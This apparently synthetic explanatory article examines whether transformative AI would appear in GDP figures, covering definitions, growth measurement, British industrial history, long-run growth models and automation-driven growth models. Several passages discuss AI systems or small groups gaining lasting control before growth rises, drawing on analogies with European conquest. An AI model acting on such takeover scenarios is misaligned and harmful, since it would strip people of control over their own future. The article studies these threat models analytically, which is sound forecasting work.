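# Advanced AI and economic growth: whether a transformation would show in GDP

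## What counts as transformative AI, and how growth is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) brought the term into use in 2016. Many of the forecasters and economists who have since adopted it quantify that change as world output growing by about 30% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for the podcast 80,000 Hours, said that thoughtful people's estimates of AI's peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to an economy growing by more than 1,000% a year.

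Two questions about advanced AI are often conflated: whether it would produce growth of around 30% a year, and whether AI systems, or people using them, could gain lasting control of important decisions before growth changed at all. They are conflated because anyone who watches growth figures for the arrival of transformative AI is assuming that growth will change early enough to be a useful signal. Separating the two questions requires careful definitions.

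### Karnofsky's definition

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was writing as a funder who wanted to know how large a cause's impact could be. He started from the most significant developments in history, chose those two revolutions, and asked whether progress in AI might compare.

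That leaves a lot to judgement, as he said himself, so he added a longer definition. AI counts as transformative under it if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology which then becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems that could perform, without help and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
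- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

None of the three descriptions includes a growth rate. The one about jobs comes closest, and Karnofsky did expect AI of that kind to transform the economy. AI could meet the one about surveillance and weapons without any economic growth. For example, a state that used AI to watch its whole population, and became impossible to remove as a result, might bring about a historic transition even if its output were flat or falling. Karnofsky wrote that whether a leap in surveillance would count depends on how it played out.

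He also meant the term to be looser than related terms. Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence one that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. AI that outdid people in a few important areas of science, but was mediocre elsewhere, could still be transformative. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* also distinguishes this term, which is defined by effects, from terms defined by abilities, and lists the economy, state power and international security among the things such AI would affect.

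Economists have tended to return to defining transformative AI by its abilities. Anton Korinek, in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), uses the term for AI that masters all the cognitive work humans can do, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the threshold at machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Both definitions are much stricter than anything Karnofsky required, so an economist and a grant-maker can agree about the technology but disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

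By 2019, most of Open Philanthropy's readers were taking its definition of transformative AI too lightly, assuming it meant something like the "fourth industrial revolution" they had heard about. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) responded with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The measures were life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy captured per person per day, a score for war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. Muehlhauser chose them largely because usable long-run data existed. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

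GDP per person is only one of the six measures. War-making capacity and democracy have more to do with who has the power to coerce others, and either could change a great deal during a decade of ordinary economic growth.

Muehlhauser added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that AI developments within a few decades would leave an impact on this scale more or less "locked in", though it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to have happened by then. He compared this to 1810, when most effects of the industrial revolution had yet to happen but may already have been all but guaranteed. So even an economic transition may become inevitable decades before it appears in the statistics.

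### How the idea became a growth rate

Transformative AI gained a numerical definition when people began forecasting its arrival, because a forecaster needs something that will clearly have happened, or not, by a given year. Ajeya Cotra made such a forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) while working at Open Philanthropy, and warned that its conclusions were not yet the organisation's institutional view. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quotes her working definition of transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. He thought this had become the standard definition.

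Cotra explained her definition of transformative AI in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview. The world economy was doubling about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. She defined it by its impact to avoid arguments about whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. She admitted that this made the definition less concrete. In practice she made a narrower forecast, of when a developer could afford the computing power to train a single model that would have the required effect if copied and used everywhere. In a summary of her report published by the research group Epoch AI, the writer suspected that Cotra would have used the same estimates under a somewhat different definition, since they relied mostly on comparisons with the computing done by brains and by evolution. If that is right,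 the growth rate in her definition had little effect on her forecast.

The condition about profitable use makes Cotra's definition hypothetical. Suppose a model could run most of the world's offices and laboratories, but regulators forbid its use or firms take thirty years to adopt it, so growth stays at 3%. The model is still transformative under this definition, because growth would have accelerated tenfold if people had used it wherever it was profitable.

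Others dropped the condition when they restated the idea. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. He reserves "explosive growth" for growth above 30%. The thresholds are close, but AI that drove growth to 25% would be transformative under Davidson's version of Cotra's definition without causing explosive growth in his sense.

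Davidson's reason for studying explosive growth depended on how transformative AI was defined. He reasoned that if economics gave strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, that would rule out explosive growth and therefore transformative AI this century. (He concluded that economics gives no such grounds.) The inference is sound if transformative AI means AI that actually produces the growth, but not under Cotra's definition, where low adoption could explain the 3%, or for Karnofsky's surveillance state. Karnofsky later gave no number, writing in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, only of AI powerful enough to bring people into a "qualitatively different future".

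### Real GDP, productivity and chain-weighting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. If every price doubled and nothing else changed, GDP at current prices would double even though the country produced no more than before. Real GDP corrects for such price changes. World GDP, which AI forecasters often call gross world product, is the total for all countries. Davidson puts growth in output per person in the richest countries at about 2% a year since 1900. World GDP grows a little faster than that because population grows and poorer countries catch up.

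Output can rise because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of the same hours and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) captures the last of these. Economists work it out by subtraction:

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - s_K\, g_K - s_L\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income going to capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for about 1.3 points of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1 point for TFP. The distinction matters for AI because a boom in building data centres adds to capital and can raise GDP without raising TFP, while a better way of running existing factories raises TFP.

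Correcting for prices is hard because prices do not all move together. For example, an economy might produce only computing and nursing care. The amount of computing doubles every year and computing gets much cheaper, while the amount of care never changes and total spending stays at $100.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing: units and price | 50 at $1.00 | 100 at $0.25 | 200 at $0.05 |
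| Care: units and price | 50 at $1.00 | 50 at $1.50 | 50 at $1.80 |
| Share of spending on computing | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Growth at year-1 prices | – | 50% | 67% |
| Chain-weighted growth | – | 31% | 15% |

One way to measure real growth is to value every year's output at year-1 prices. Output goes from $100 to $150 to $250, so growth speeds up. But in year 3 this method still values a unit of computing at a dollar, though it sells for five cents. Chain-weighting avoids this problem by calculating each year's growth with up-to-date prices and then linking the years. Between years 1 and 2, output grows by 50% at year-1 prices and by 14% at year-2 prices. The US national accounts take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, $\sqrt{1.50 \times 1.143} \approx 1.31$, or growth of 31%. The same calculation for the following year gives 15%.

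Each good's growth counts roughly in proportion to its current share of spending. Computing doubled both times, but its contribution to growth halved because people were spending a smaller share of their money on it. If the lower price had led them to buy so much more computing that its share rose, its contribution would have grown. Korinek notes in his NBER summary that AI cannot make everything cheaper relative to everything else, so the relative prices of computers and robots may fall while those of energy, food and housing rise.

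### Doubling times

Annual percentages are hard to picture at the speeds in question, so people who write about AI and growth often give the time that output takes to double. At a steady growth rate $g$, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years | Time to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 101 years |
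| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times | 17 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 11 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | 4.3 years |

Cotra's two and a half years works out at about 32% a year, slightly above the range Davidson attributes to her. The rows for 19% and 100% come from a separate debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow. By his test, as Kokotajlo reports it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Even that four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate.

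The table includes a twentyfold increase because, according to Korinek, living standards in advanced economies have risen by about that much since the industrial revolution. World output would grow twentyfold in a little over a decade at 30% a year, and in about 51 years at 6%. With a stable population, 51 years of 6% growth would give people as large a gain as two centuries of industry gave the rich countries, without growth ever coming near Cotra's threshold. Her threshold therefore adds a requirement of speed to Karnofsky's requirement of size, which is reasonable if fast change is what makes AI dangerous or hard to govern.

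### Control

A shift of control is a lasting change in who or what decides important outcomes, whether or not output changes. A point of no return is a narrower concept, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo uses the term in this sense and expects it to be more like a drawn-out loss of influence than a single day.

GDP does not measure a shift of control or a point of no return. It adds up the market value of what an economy produces, so a factory that makes the same goods contributes the same amount when someone else takes control of it. Kokotajlo treats faster growth and a point of no return as separate effects of improving AI, which may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays, so either could come years before the other. Control could also pass from one group of people to another while both could still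 rein in their AI systems, which would be a shift of control without a point of no return. An economy could also double every three years without a shift of control, under the same governments, courts and owners.

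## The historical record: growth in the Industrial Revolution and conquest before it

The Industrial Revolution is the usual comparison for transformative AI, so it matters how it appeared in the growth figures. It began in Britain, which has better early records than almost any other country, and British growth stayed low for decades after the famous inventions. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans had conquered large parts of the Americas and come to dominate the oceans while the world economy grew by a fraction of a percent a year.

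### Growth in Britain

Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760. James Hargreaves built his spinning jenny in the 1760s, and in 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame and James Watt his improved steam engine. Yet British GDP grew by only 0.64% a year between 1760 and 1780, according to 1992 estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. Population grew almost as fast, so output per person hardly rose. GDP growth then rose to 1.38% a year between 1780 and 1801, and 1.90% between 1801 and 1830. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had reported a much sharper acceleration, but most later research supports the slower version.

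Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors have since rebuilt the annual record back to 1270, using manorial accounts, probate inventories, farm accounts and trade records. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) gives the annual growth rates below, in percent. They cover England until 1700, Great Britain until 1870 and the United Kingdom after that.

| Period | GDP per person | Population | GDP |
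|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76 | −1.06 | −0.30 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

At 0.44% a year, output per person takes about 158 years to double. Even in the first half of the nineteenth century, it grew no faster than in the half-century after the Black Death, when incomes rose because the plague had left fewer people to share the same land. The two periods would have been hard to tell apart from the growth of output per person alone. After 1800, however, incomes rose while the population was growing quickly, which was new. Broadberry argues that the Industrial Revolution had more to do with the economy shrinking less often than with it growing faster.

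Growth was so slow partly because the industries that changed first were small. Cotton made up about 7% of industrial output in the late eighteenth century, and industry about a third of GDP, so cotton was a little over 2% of the economy. If cotton output had grown by 10% a year, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. Industrial output as a whole grew by 1.5% a year between 1759 and 1801 and by 3% a year over the next fifty years. Farming was almost as large as industry in 1801, and its output grew by less than 1% a year in both periods.

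The agreement between the two reconstructions is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Broadberry's team used Crafts and Harley's index of industrial production for 1700 to 1870, with some new series added. The team also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any measured gain per person in those sectors.

*Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth) provides better confirmation, using different sources and a different method. If wages, rents and the returns on capital rise faster than the prices of goods, the same inputs must be producing more. The paper measures productivity growth between 1770 and 1860 in this way and again finds that it was slow. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews the research since then and still finds a gradual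 acceleration with no "take-off". An earlier revision by Crafts had somewhat raised the estimated growth of output per industrial worker but had not changed the overall picture.

Gregory Clark disagrees. His estimates, based on incomes instead of output, put living standards during the Industrial Revolution no higher than four centuries earlier. That would make the later break with the past sharper, though Clark too sees some slow growth from about 1600.

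An observer watching from 1760 for a clear rise in Britain's trend growth would have waited about 60 to 90 years, depending on which estimate of the break is used. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) fitted a trend whose growth rate could change at a few dates. They estimated that output per person grew by almost nothing until 1663, by 0.84% a year until 1707, by 0.27% until 1822 and by 1.03% after that. They chose the dates by eye, guided by the narrative from Broadberry's team, so 1822 is approximate. Other researchers, who allowed for just two breaks, put the later one in 1853.

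World growth was also slow to accelerate. Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, or roughly 0.4% growth a year, and the next, which ended in 1860, took about 100 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. Output doubled again in the forty years to 1900, at about 1.7% a year, more than a century after Watt's patent.

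### Acceleration over ten thousand years

Growth can be slow during one revolution and still accelerate dramatically over a longer period. Davidson points out that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. Whether history gives any reason to expect one depends on what kind of pattern growth has followed, and people who have fitted models to it disagree about that.

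The economist Robin Hanson reads the record as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes three such "growth modes" since the first humans. In the version he prefers, from a revision made in 2000, they look like this:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
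| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Industry takes over so late in this model because Hanson lets old and new growth modes support each other, which spreads the change over centuries. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were as large as earlier ones, including the jump from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting, world output would double every one to three weeks. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) calls this evidence weak.

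Growth since then has not matched Hanson's model, which implies that it should be rising towards a doubling of output every six years, or nearly 12% a year. World output still takes more than twenty years to double. Hanson also estimated when a fourth mode would arrive if the industrial one lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had. He got 1976 and 1996, both already past when he published them. With so few transitions to learn from, any estimate of the next one's size and date is close to guesswork.

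The same paper more usefully suggests that a new growth mode may exist on a small scale long before it affects total output. Hanson proposed science as the early form of the industrial mode. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. Someone in 1800 would have learned more about the coming century by counting journals than by measuring world GDP, even if that had been possible. But it is hard to know beforehand which of the many small, fast-growing activities will transform the economy, and Hanson notes that almost all of them slow down before they can.

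David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the whole record with a single smooth process. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on an equation in which growth depends on the size of the economy:

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of world output $y$, $s$ is a constant, and $B$ sets how strongly growth rises with size. The growth rate is constant if $B$ is zero, but if $B$ is above zero, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes $2^{-B}$ times as long as the last. Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 9.3, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years.

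Roodman added random shocks to this equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century changes the starting point for the next. He then fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Kokotajlo calculated from that date that growth would reach a transformative level around 2037, though he thinks the model is a poor way to forecast AI.

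Because output cannot become infinite, Roodman takes the result to mean that the model leaves out something that would start to matter as growth sped up. When he added a stock of natural resources that production depletes, simulated output soared and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it looks after two centuries of fairly steady growth.

The projected date of the explosion does not change much with the choice of GDP data. Adding three much older observations, which go back to a million years BC, gives 2041, or 2060 if the data after 1950 are annual instead of one figure per decade. The same model fitted to world population gives a much later date, 2175.

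A bigger problem is that the economy is already growing more slowly than the model implies. Without the random shocks, the equation implies that growth $t$ years before output becomes infinite is $1/(Bt)$. If that date were 2047, the economy should have been growing by about 9% a year in 2026, three times the actual rate. Roodman found the same weakness when he fitted the model only to the data available before each date. Output was higher than predicted during the first century of the Industrial Revolution, but has been lower than predicted since 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also reports that growth over the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

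In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on 13 November 2026. This older forecast has failed, since the world had a little over eight billion people on that date.

### How good are the early data?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that anyone can know whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* he tests and rejects the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to output. He also collects radiocarbon evidence that farming accelerated growth at different times in different regions. He thinks the past ten thousand years were too varied for a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters, and concludes that "we may in fact just be very ignorant".

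This is because of how Roodman had to build his series. Population estimates for the distant past largely copy and adjust one another, and one database lists margins of error of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Up to 1500, Roodman had estimates of income per person only for AD 1, 1000 and 1500. He assumed bare subsistence in 10,000 BC and filled the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population, so most of the early output figures contain little information beyond the population estimates.

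Errors this large make the growth rates very uncertain. An economy that doubles in a thousand years grows by 0.07% a year, so if the estimate for one end of the period is wrong by a factor of two, true growth could have been zero or twice as fast. Even the direction of change is in doubt. Angus Maddison, whose figures Roodman used, estimated that income per person fell from $467 to $453 in the first millennium and then rose to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method puts nearly all the growth up to 1500 in the first millennium.

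Roodman tested whether his projection would change if the old figures were all too high or all too low, and the date at which output becomes infinite moved only to 2050 or 2043. This is reassuring evidence that growth is much faster now than in antiquity. It does little to show whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps, because the test shifts the whole early series in one direction, while the shape of the curve depends on errors that differ from one date to the next.

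In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that the exact proportion between growth and output does not matter, because any value of $B$ above zero eventually leads to infinite output. His own estimate is about half the value that Garfinkel rejected. He conceded that growth may well have risen in episodes, but argued that a series of ever faster episodes, like Hanson's, would have much the same result if it continued. He also allowed that the episodes might be over, and that with data this bad it was not obvious that elaborate mathematics taught more than informal argument. Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, provisionally accepted Garfinkel's basic point that the data cannot show how growth was changing in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution.

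The accelerating trend is therefore a reason not to treat 3% growth as a ceiling, but it is a poor guide to timing because the model fails where the data are best.

### The fall in birth rates

If growth really did accelerate for thousands of years, something must have stopped it. Davidson's explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so doubling workers, machines and ideas together more than doubles output. For most of history, extra output also let more people survive, and those people had more ideas, which raised output again. This kind of feedback loop produces accelerating growth.

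From about 1880, people in the richer countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, and Davidson argues that without that link nothing remained to make growth accelerate. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since 1900, as the theory predicts.

For the world as a whole, however, growth kept rising for most of a century after 1880. World output took 40 years to double at the end of the nineteenth century and only 15 in the doubling that ended in 1975. Much of this rise is probably because poorer countries were catching up and their birth rates fell later than those of richer countries. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has halved since.

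The United States is harder to explain. Roodman notes that its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet its output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820. If ideas simply came from people, growth should have slowed considerably. Davidson argues that the number of researchers kept growing much faster than the population, which made up for diminishing returns to research. The number of researchers cannot keep growing like this forever if the supply of young people shrinks, so he considers stagnation this century as plausible as explosive growth.

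Roodman finds accelerating growth easier to derive from economic theory than steady growth, which models usually produce only because economists assume it. The steady growth of the past two centuries might therefore be a pause in the acceleration, or the start of a decline. In an article for Open Philanthropy, he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but that nobody can be certain this one will.

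Birth rates are still the best explanation for why growth stopped accelerating, because they provide a mechanism and changed at roughly the right time. On this explanation, growth would accelerate again if something else could replace people in the loop. Growth models in which AI systems replace people quantify this possibility.

### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo uses the same history to argue that control of much of the world changed hands before world growth rose. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and they coerced many coastal kingdoms they did not rule. World output at that time still seems to have been on the same path as in antiquity, and he dates the real rise in growth to about 1850.

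He thinks the rest of the world had passed something like a point of no return by then. In the year 1000 it was unclear whether Western powers, Eastern powers, or neither would come to dominate, but by 1700 it was fairly clear that the West would, and people outside Europe could do little to change that.

His claim is better supported for the sea than for the land. Spain had destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, but in 1700 indigenous peoples still held much of the interior of both American continents, including the Great Plains, Patagonia and most of the Amazon. The Dutch held ports and the most valuable spice islands in the East Indies, while local rulers governed most of Java and Sumatra. Europeans also lost wars in this period. The Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662, the Mughal Empire defeated the English East India Company in a war that ended in 1690, and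 Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698.

Britain's conquest of India got under way only after the Battle of Plassey in 1757. European states seized most of Africa after 1880, when industry was already supplying steamships and machine guns and British growth had already risen. So the sequence Kokotajlo describes fits the Americas and the sea lanes well but Africa badly. India falls in between, because the British took much of it while their economy was growing by 1 or 2% a year.

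The conquest of Mexico is also weaker evidence than it first appears for another of his claims, that a modest technological lead can be enough to take over. Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and had won by 1521. But smallpox broke out in the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs also fought on the Spanish side. Steel, horses and guns mattered, but nobody knows whether they would have been enough without the epidemic.

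Cortés had allies, so he did not have to overpower Mexico by himself. He could join an existing conflict and come out of it in charge. A small group of people or AI systems might gain power in a similar way, through supporters who expected to benefit.

Epidemics then killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas, and output there must have fallen with it. One of the largest transfers of control in history therefore coincided with an economic collapse there, and a forecaster watching for faster growth would have missed the transfer.

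Total GDP was a poor guide to the outcome of later conflicts too. When Britain went to war with Qing China in 1839, China had the world's largest economy, several times the size of Britain's by the usual estimates. Britain won within three years, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to foreign trade. China's output was large because it had some 400 million people, and most of that output went on feeding, clothing and housing them. Britain produced much more per person, and its state could turn the surplus into a modern navy.

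Output per person does not always reflect a transformation either. Spain acquired the largest empire in the Americas, but Spaniards were probably no richer in 1700 than in 1500.

One reason for caution about this precedent is that two centuries passed between Columbus's first voyage and 1700, which gave people a long time to notice that power was shifting. Kokotajlo would reply that AI may compress the sequence. He cites Christiano's description of a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. At that pace, the 150 years between 1700 and the rise in world growth would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. This assumes that conquest and growth would speed up by the same factor, and there is no particular reason why they should.

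Growth had also begun to change in north-western Europe. Output per person in England rose by 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, after a long period of near-stagnation. By 1700 it was about twice the Indian level, and Holland's was nearly three times the Indian level. This was hard to see in world output because north-western Europe was such a small part of it. On Christiano's figures, world output grew about three times as fast between 1570 and 1765 as in the six centuries before, though the rate was still under 0.4% a year and the early numbers are doubtful. An observer with good regional statistics might therefore have had some warning about the Dutch and the English, but hardly any about the Spanish.

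Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He expects that people could find other cases that fit at least as well, and he is unsure what in this one corresponds to an AI system with the wrong goals. It might be companies that became more powerful than governments, or colonists who broke away from the country that sent them. He also considers that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships and AI to the steam engine, in which case the counterpart of the conquests is already under way. He concludes only that if AI did bring about a point of no return before growth rose, this would not be wholly out of line with history.

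## Growth models in which automation makes growth accelerate

Extra output no longer seems to lead to more workers, because birth rates have fallen. Machines that could do people's work would restore that link, since any economy can spend extra output on more machines. In the fairly simple models economists have used to study this, whether growth speeds up depends mostly on how much of the work machines can do and how quickly research gets harder.

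### Robots that build robots

In a textbook model of today's economy, output $Y$ depends on the stock of machines and buildings $K$, the number of workers $L$ and the level of technology $A$:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

If the number of machines grows by 1% and the number of workers stays the same, output grows by only about a third of 1%, because there are too few people to make full use of the machines. That output then funds a smaller percentage increase in machines, while old ones wear out. Growth from adding machines therefore fades, and in the long run output per person rises only as fast as better technology allows.

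Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin their review of the main models with this case, where output is simply

$$Y = AK$$

$A$ now has a concrete meaning: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share $s$ of output in new machines, and a share $\delta$ of the existing ones wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

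$$g = sA - \delta$$

If machines don't wear out, growth equals the saving rate times $A$. Adding 1% to the machines adds 1% to output, which is enough to build another 1% of machines, so growth doesn't slow. If a robot takes two years to build a copy of itself, $A$ is 0.5, and an economy that invests a quarter of its output grows by 12.5% a year without any new inventions.

Growth of 30% a year would require robots that produce much more for their cost than today's capital does. Epoch AI collected the relevant figures for its simulation model, *GATE* (2025). The world saves about 27% of its output, and ordinary capital wears out at about 6.5% a year. At those rates, a robot would have to produce goods worth its own cost in about nine months for the economy to grow 30% a year. The world now produces about $110 trillion a year with about $450 trillion of capital, or 24 cents for each dollar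 of capital, and it uses 3.6 billion workers to do so. If machines replaced those workers but the ratio of capital to output stayed the same, the economy would hardly grow at all.

Growth speeds up further if the robots improve. When $A$ rises at a steady rate $g_A$, output grows at about $g_A + sA$, so the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. The acceleration can be gradual. If $A$ starts at 0.5 and improves by 2% a year, and people invest a quarter of output, growth begins at 14.5% a year and takes about 40 years to pass 30%.

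Saving pays for new robots. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about saving, growth would still accelerate even if people tended to save less as they got richer, because better robots also raise the return on saving. Land and minerals are a more serious limit, but owners of land and other natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5% while machines took over all the work, long-run growth would be 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20% a year. The multiple is about 1.5 when machines earn a third of income.

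The argument also doesn't require robots to become cheaper. If a machine that does everything a person does can be built at some price, and wages keep rising, hiring people will eventually cost more than building the machine. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth of this kind is likely at some point, whether or not current data show it coming. The timing can't be inferred from this conclusion, and at 2% wage growth the wait could be very long.

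### Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers

The robot economy model assumes that technology is fixed or improves for reasons the model doesn't explain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make three separate arguments that AI that can broadly replace workers could push growth above 30% a year. They count growth only when world output exceeds its previous peak, which excludes recovery from a disaster.

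Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that full automation would produce increasing returns. Doubling the machines in a fully automated economy doubles output if technology stays the same. But some of those machines do research, which improves technology too. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from earlier work that technology in the United States has grown about 0.32 times as fast as research effort. At that rate, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%, so doubling everything raises output about two and a half times. When the extra output is reinvested, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which makes growth hyperbolic.

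Growth could still be hyperbolic if doubling the machines with fixed technology less than doubled output, perhaps because some resource was scarce. Research would make up the difference as long as a 1% increase in machines raised output by more than 0.68%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument for hyperbolic growth strong because the same theory accounts reasonably well for accelerating growth in the distant past and steady growth more recently. They acknowledge that if growth depends on institutions instead, more research effort might achieve much less.

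Their next argument does without better technology altogether and relies on the speed at which a workforce of AI systems could expand. In a model with fixed technology, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

$$\text{cost of one AI worker} \;\le\; s^{10/7} \times 150{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

where $s$ is again the saving rate, and the cost covers the chips and electricity for an AI system that does as much work as an average person.

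To estimate that cost, they assumed that AI software could be as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, enough chips to match the brain cost about 15,000 dollars. The world would then need to save at least 20% of its output, which it already does.

This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, which is within the range of serious estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the world would have to save everything it produces. Chips also wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu ignore this at first, then calculate that if capital of every kind wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. *GATE* uses the same 30% rate for chips, based on failures in a large American supercomputer. Many jobs also require a body, and an industrial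 robot costs around $100,000. But the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, so an AI worker that costs $150,000 now would cost $15,000 in about eight years. The argument is therefore much stronger if capable AI arrives in the 2030s than it would have been in 2023.

Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that adding workers is different from making people richer. Doubling the population without new technology would roughly double output, but nobody would be better off. If AI systems consume nothing, doubling their number has to make each human consumer richer, which may require better goods as well as more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people could consume far more without new inventions, since raising the average person to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times.

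The remaining argument is that automation could cause a one-off burst of growth. Suppose AI takes over nine tenths of all tasks and can do practically unlimited amounts of them. People can then concentrate on the last tenth, with ten times as many workers on each task as before. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output rises a hundredfold. Output may never rise again after that, but if the increase took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period.

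The weak point is the assumption that AI input is "practically unlimited". If AI could add only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, under 3% of the human labour force. They regard this as the least robust of their arguments. Overall, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

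### Automated research and diminishing returns

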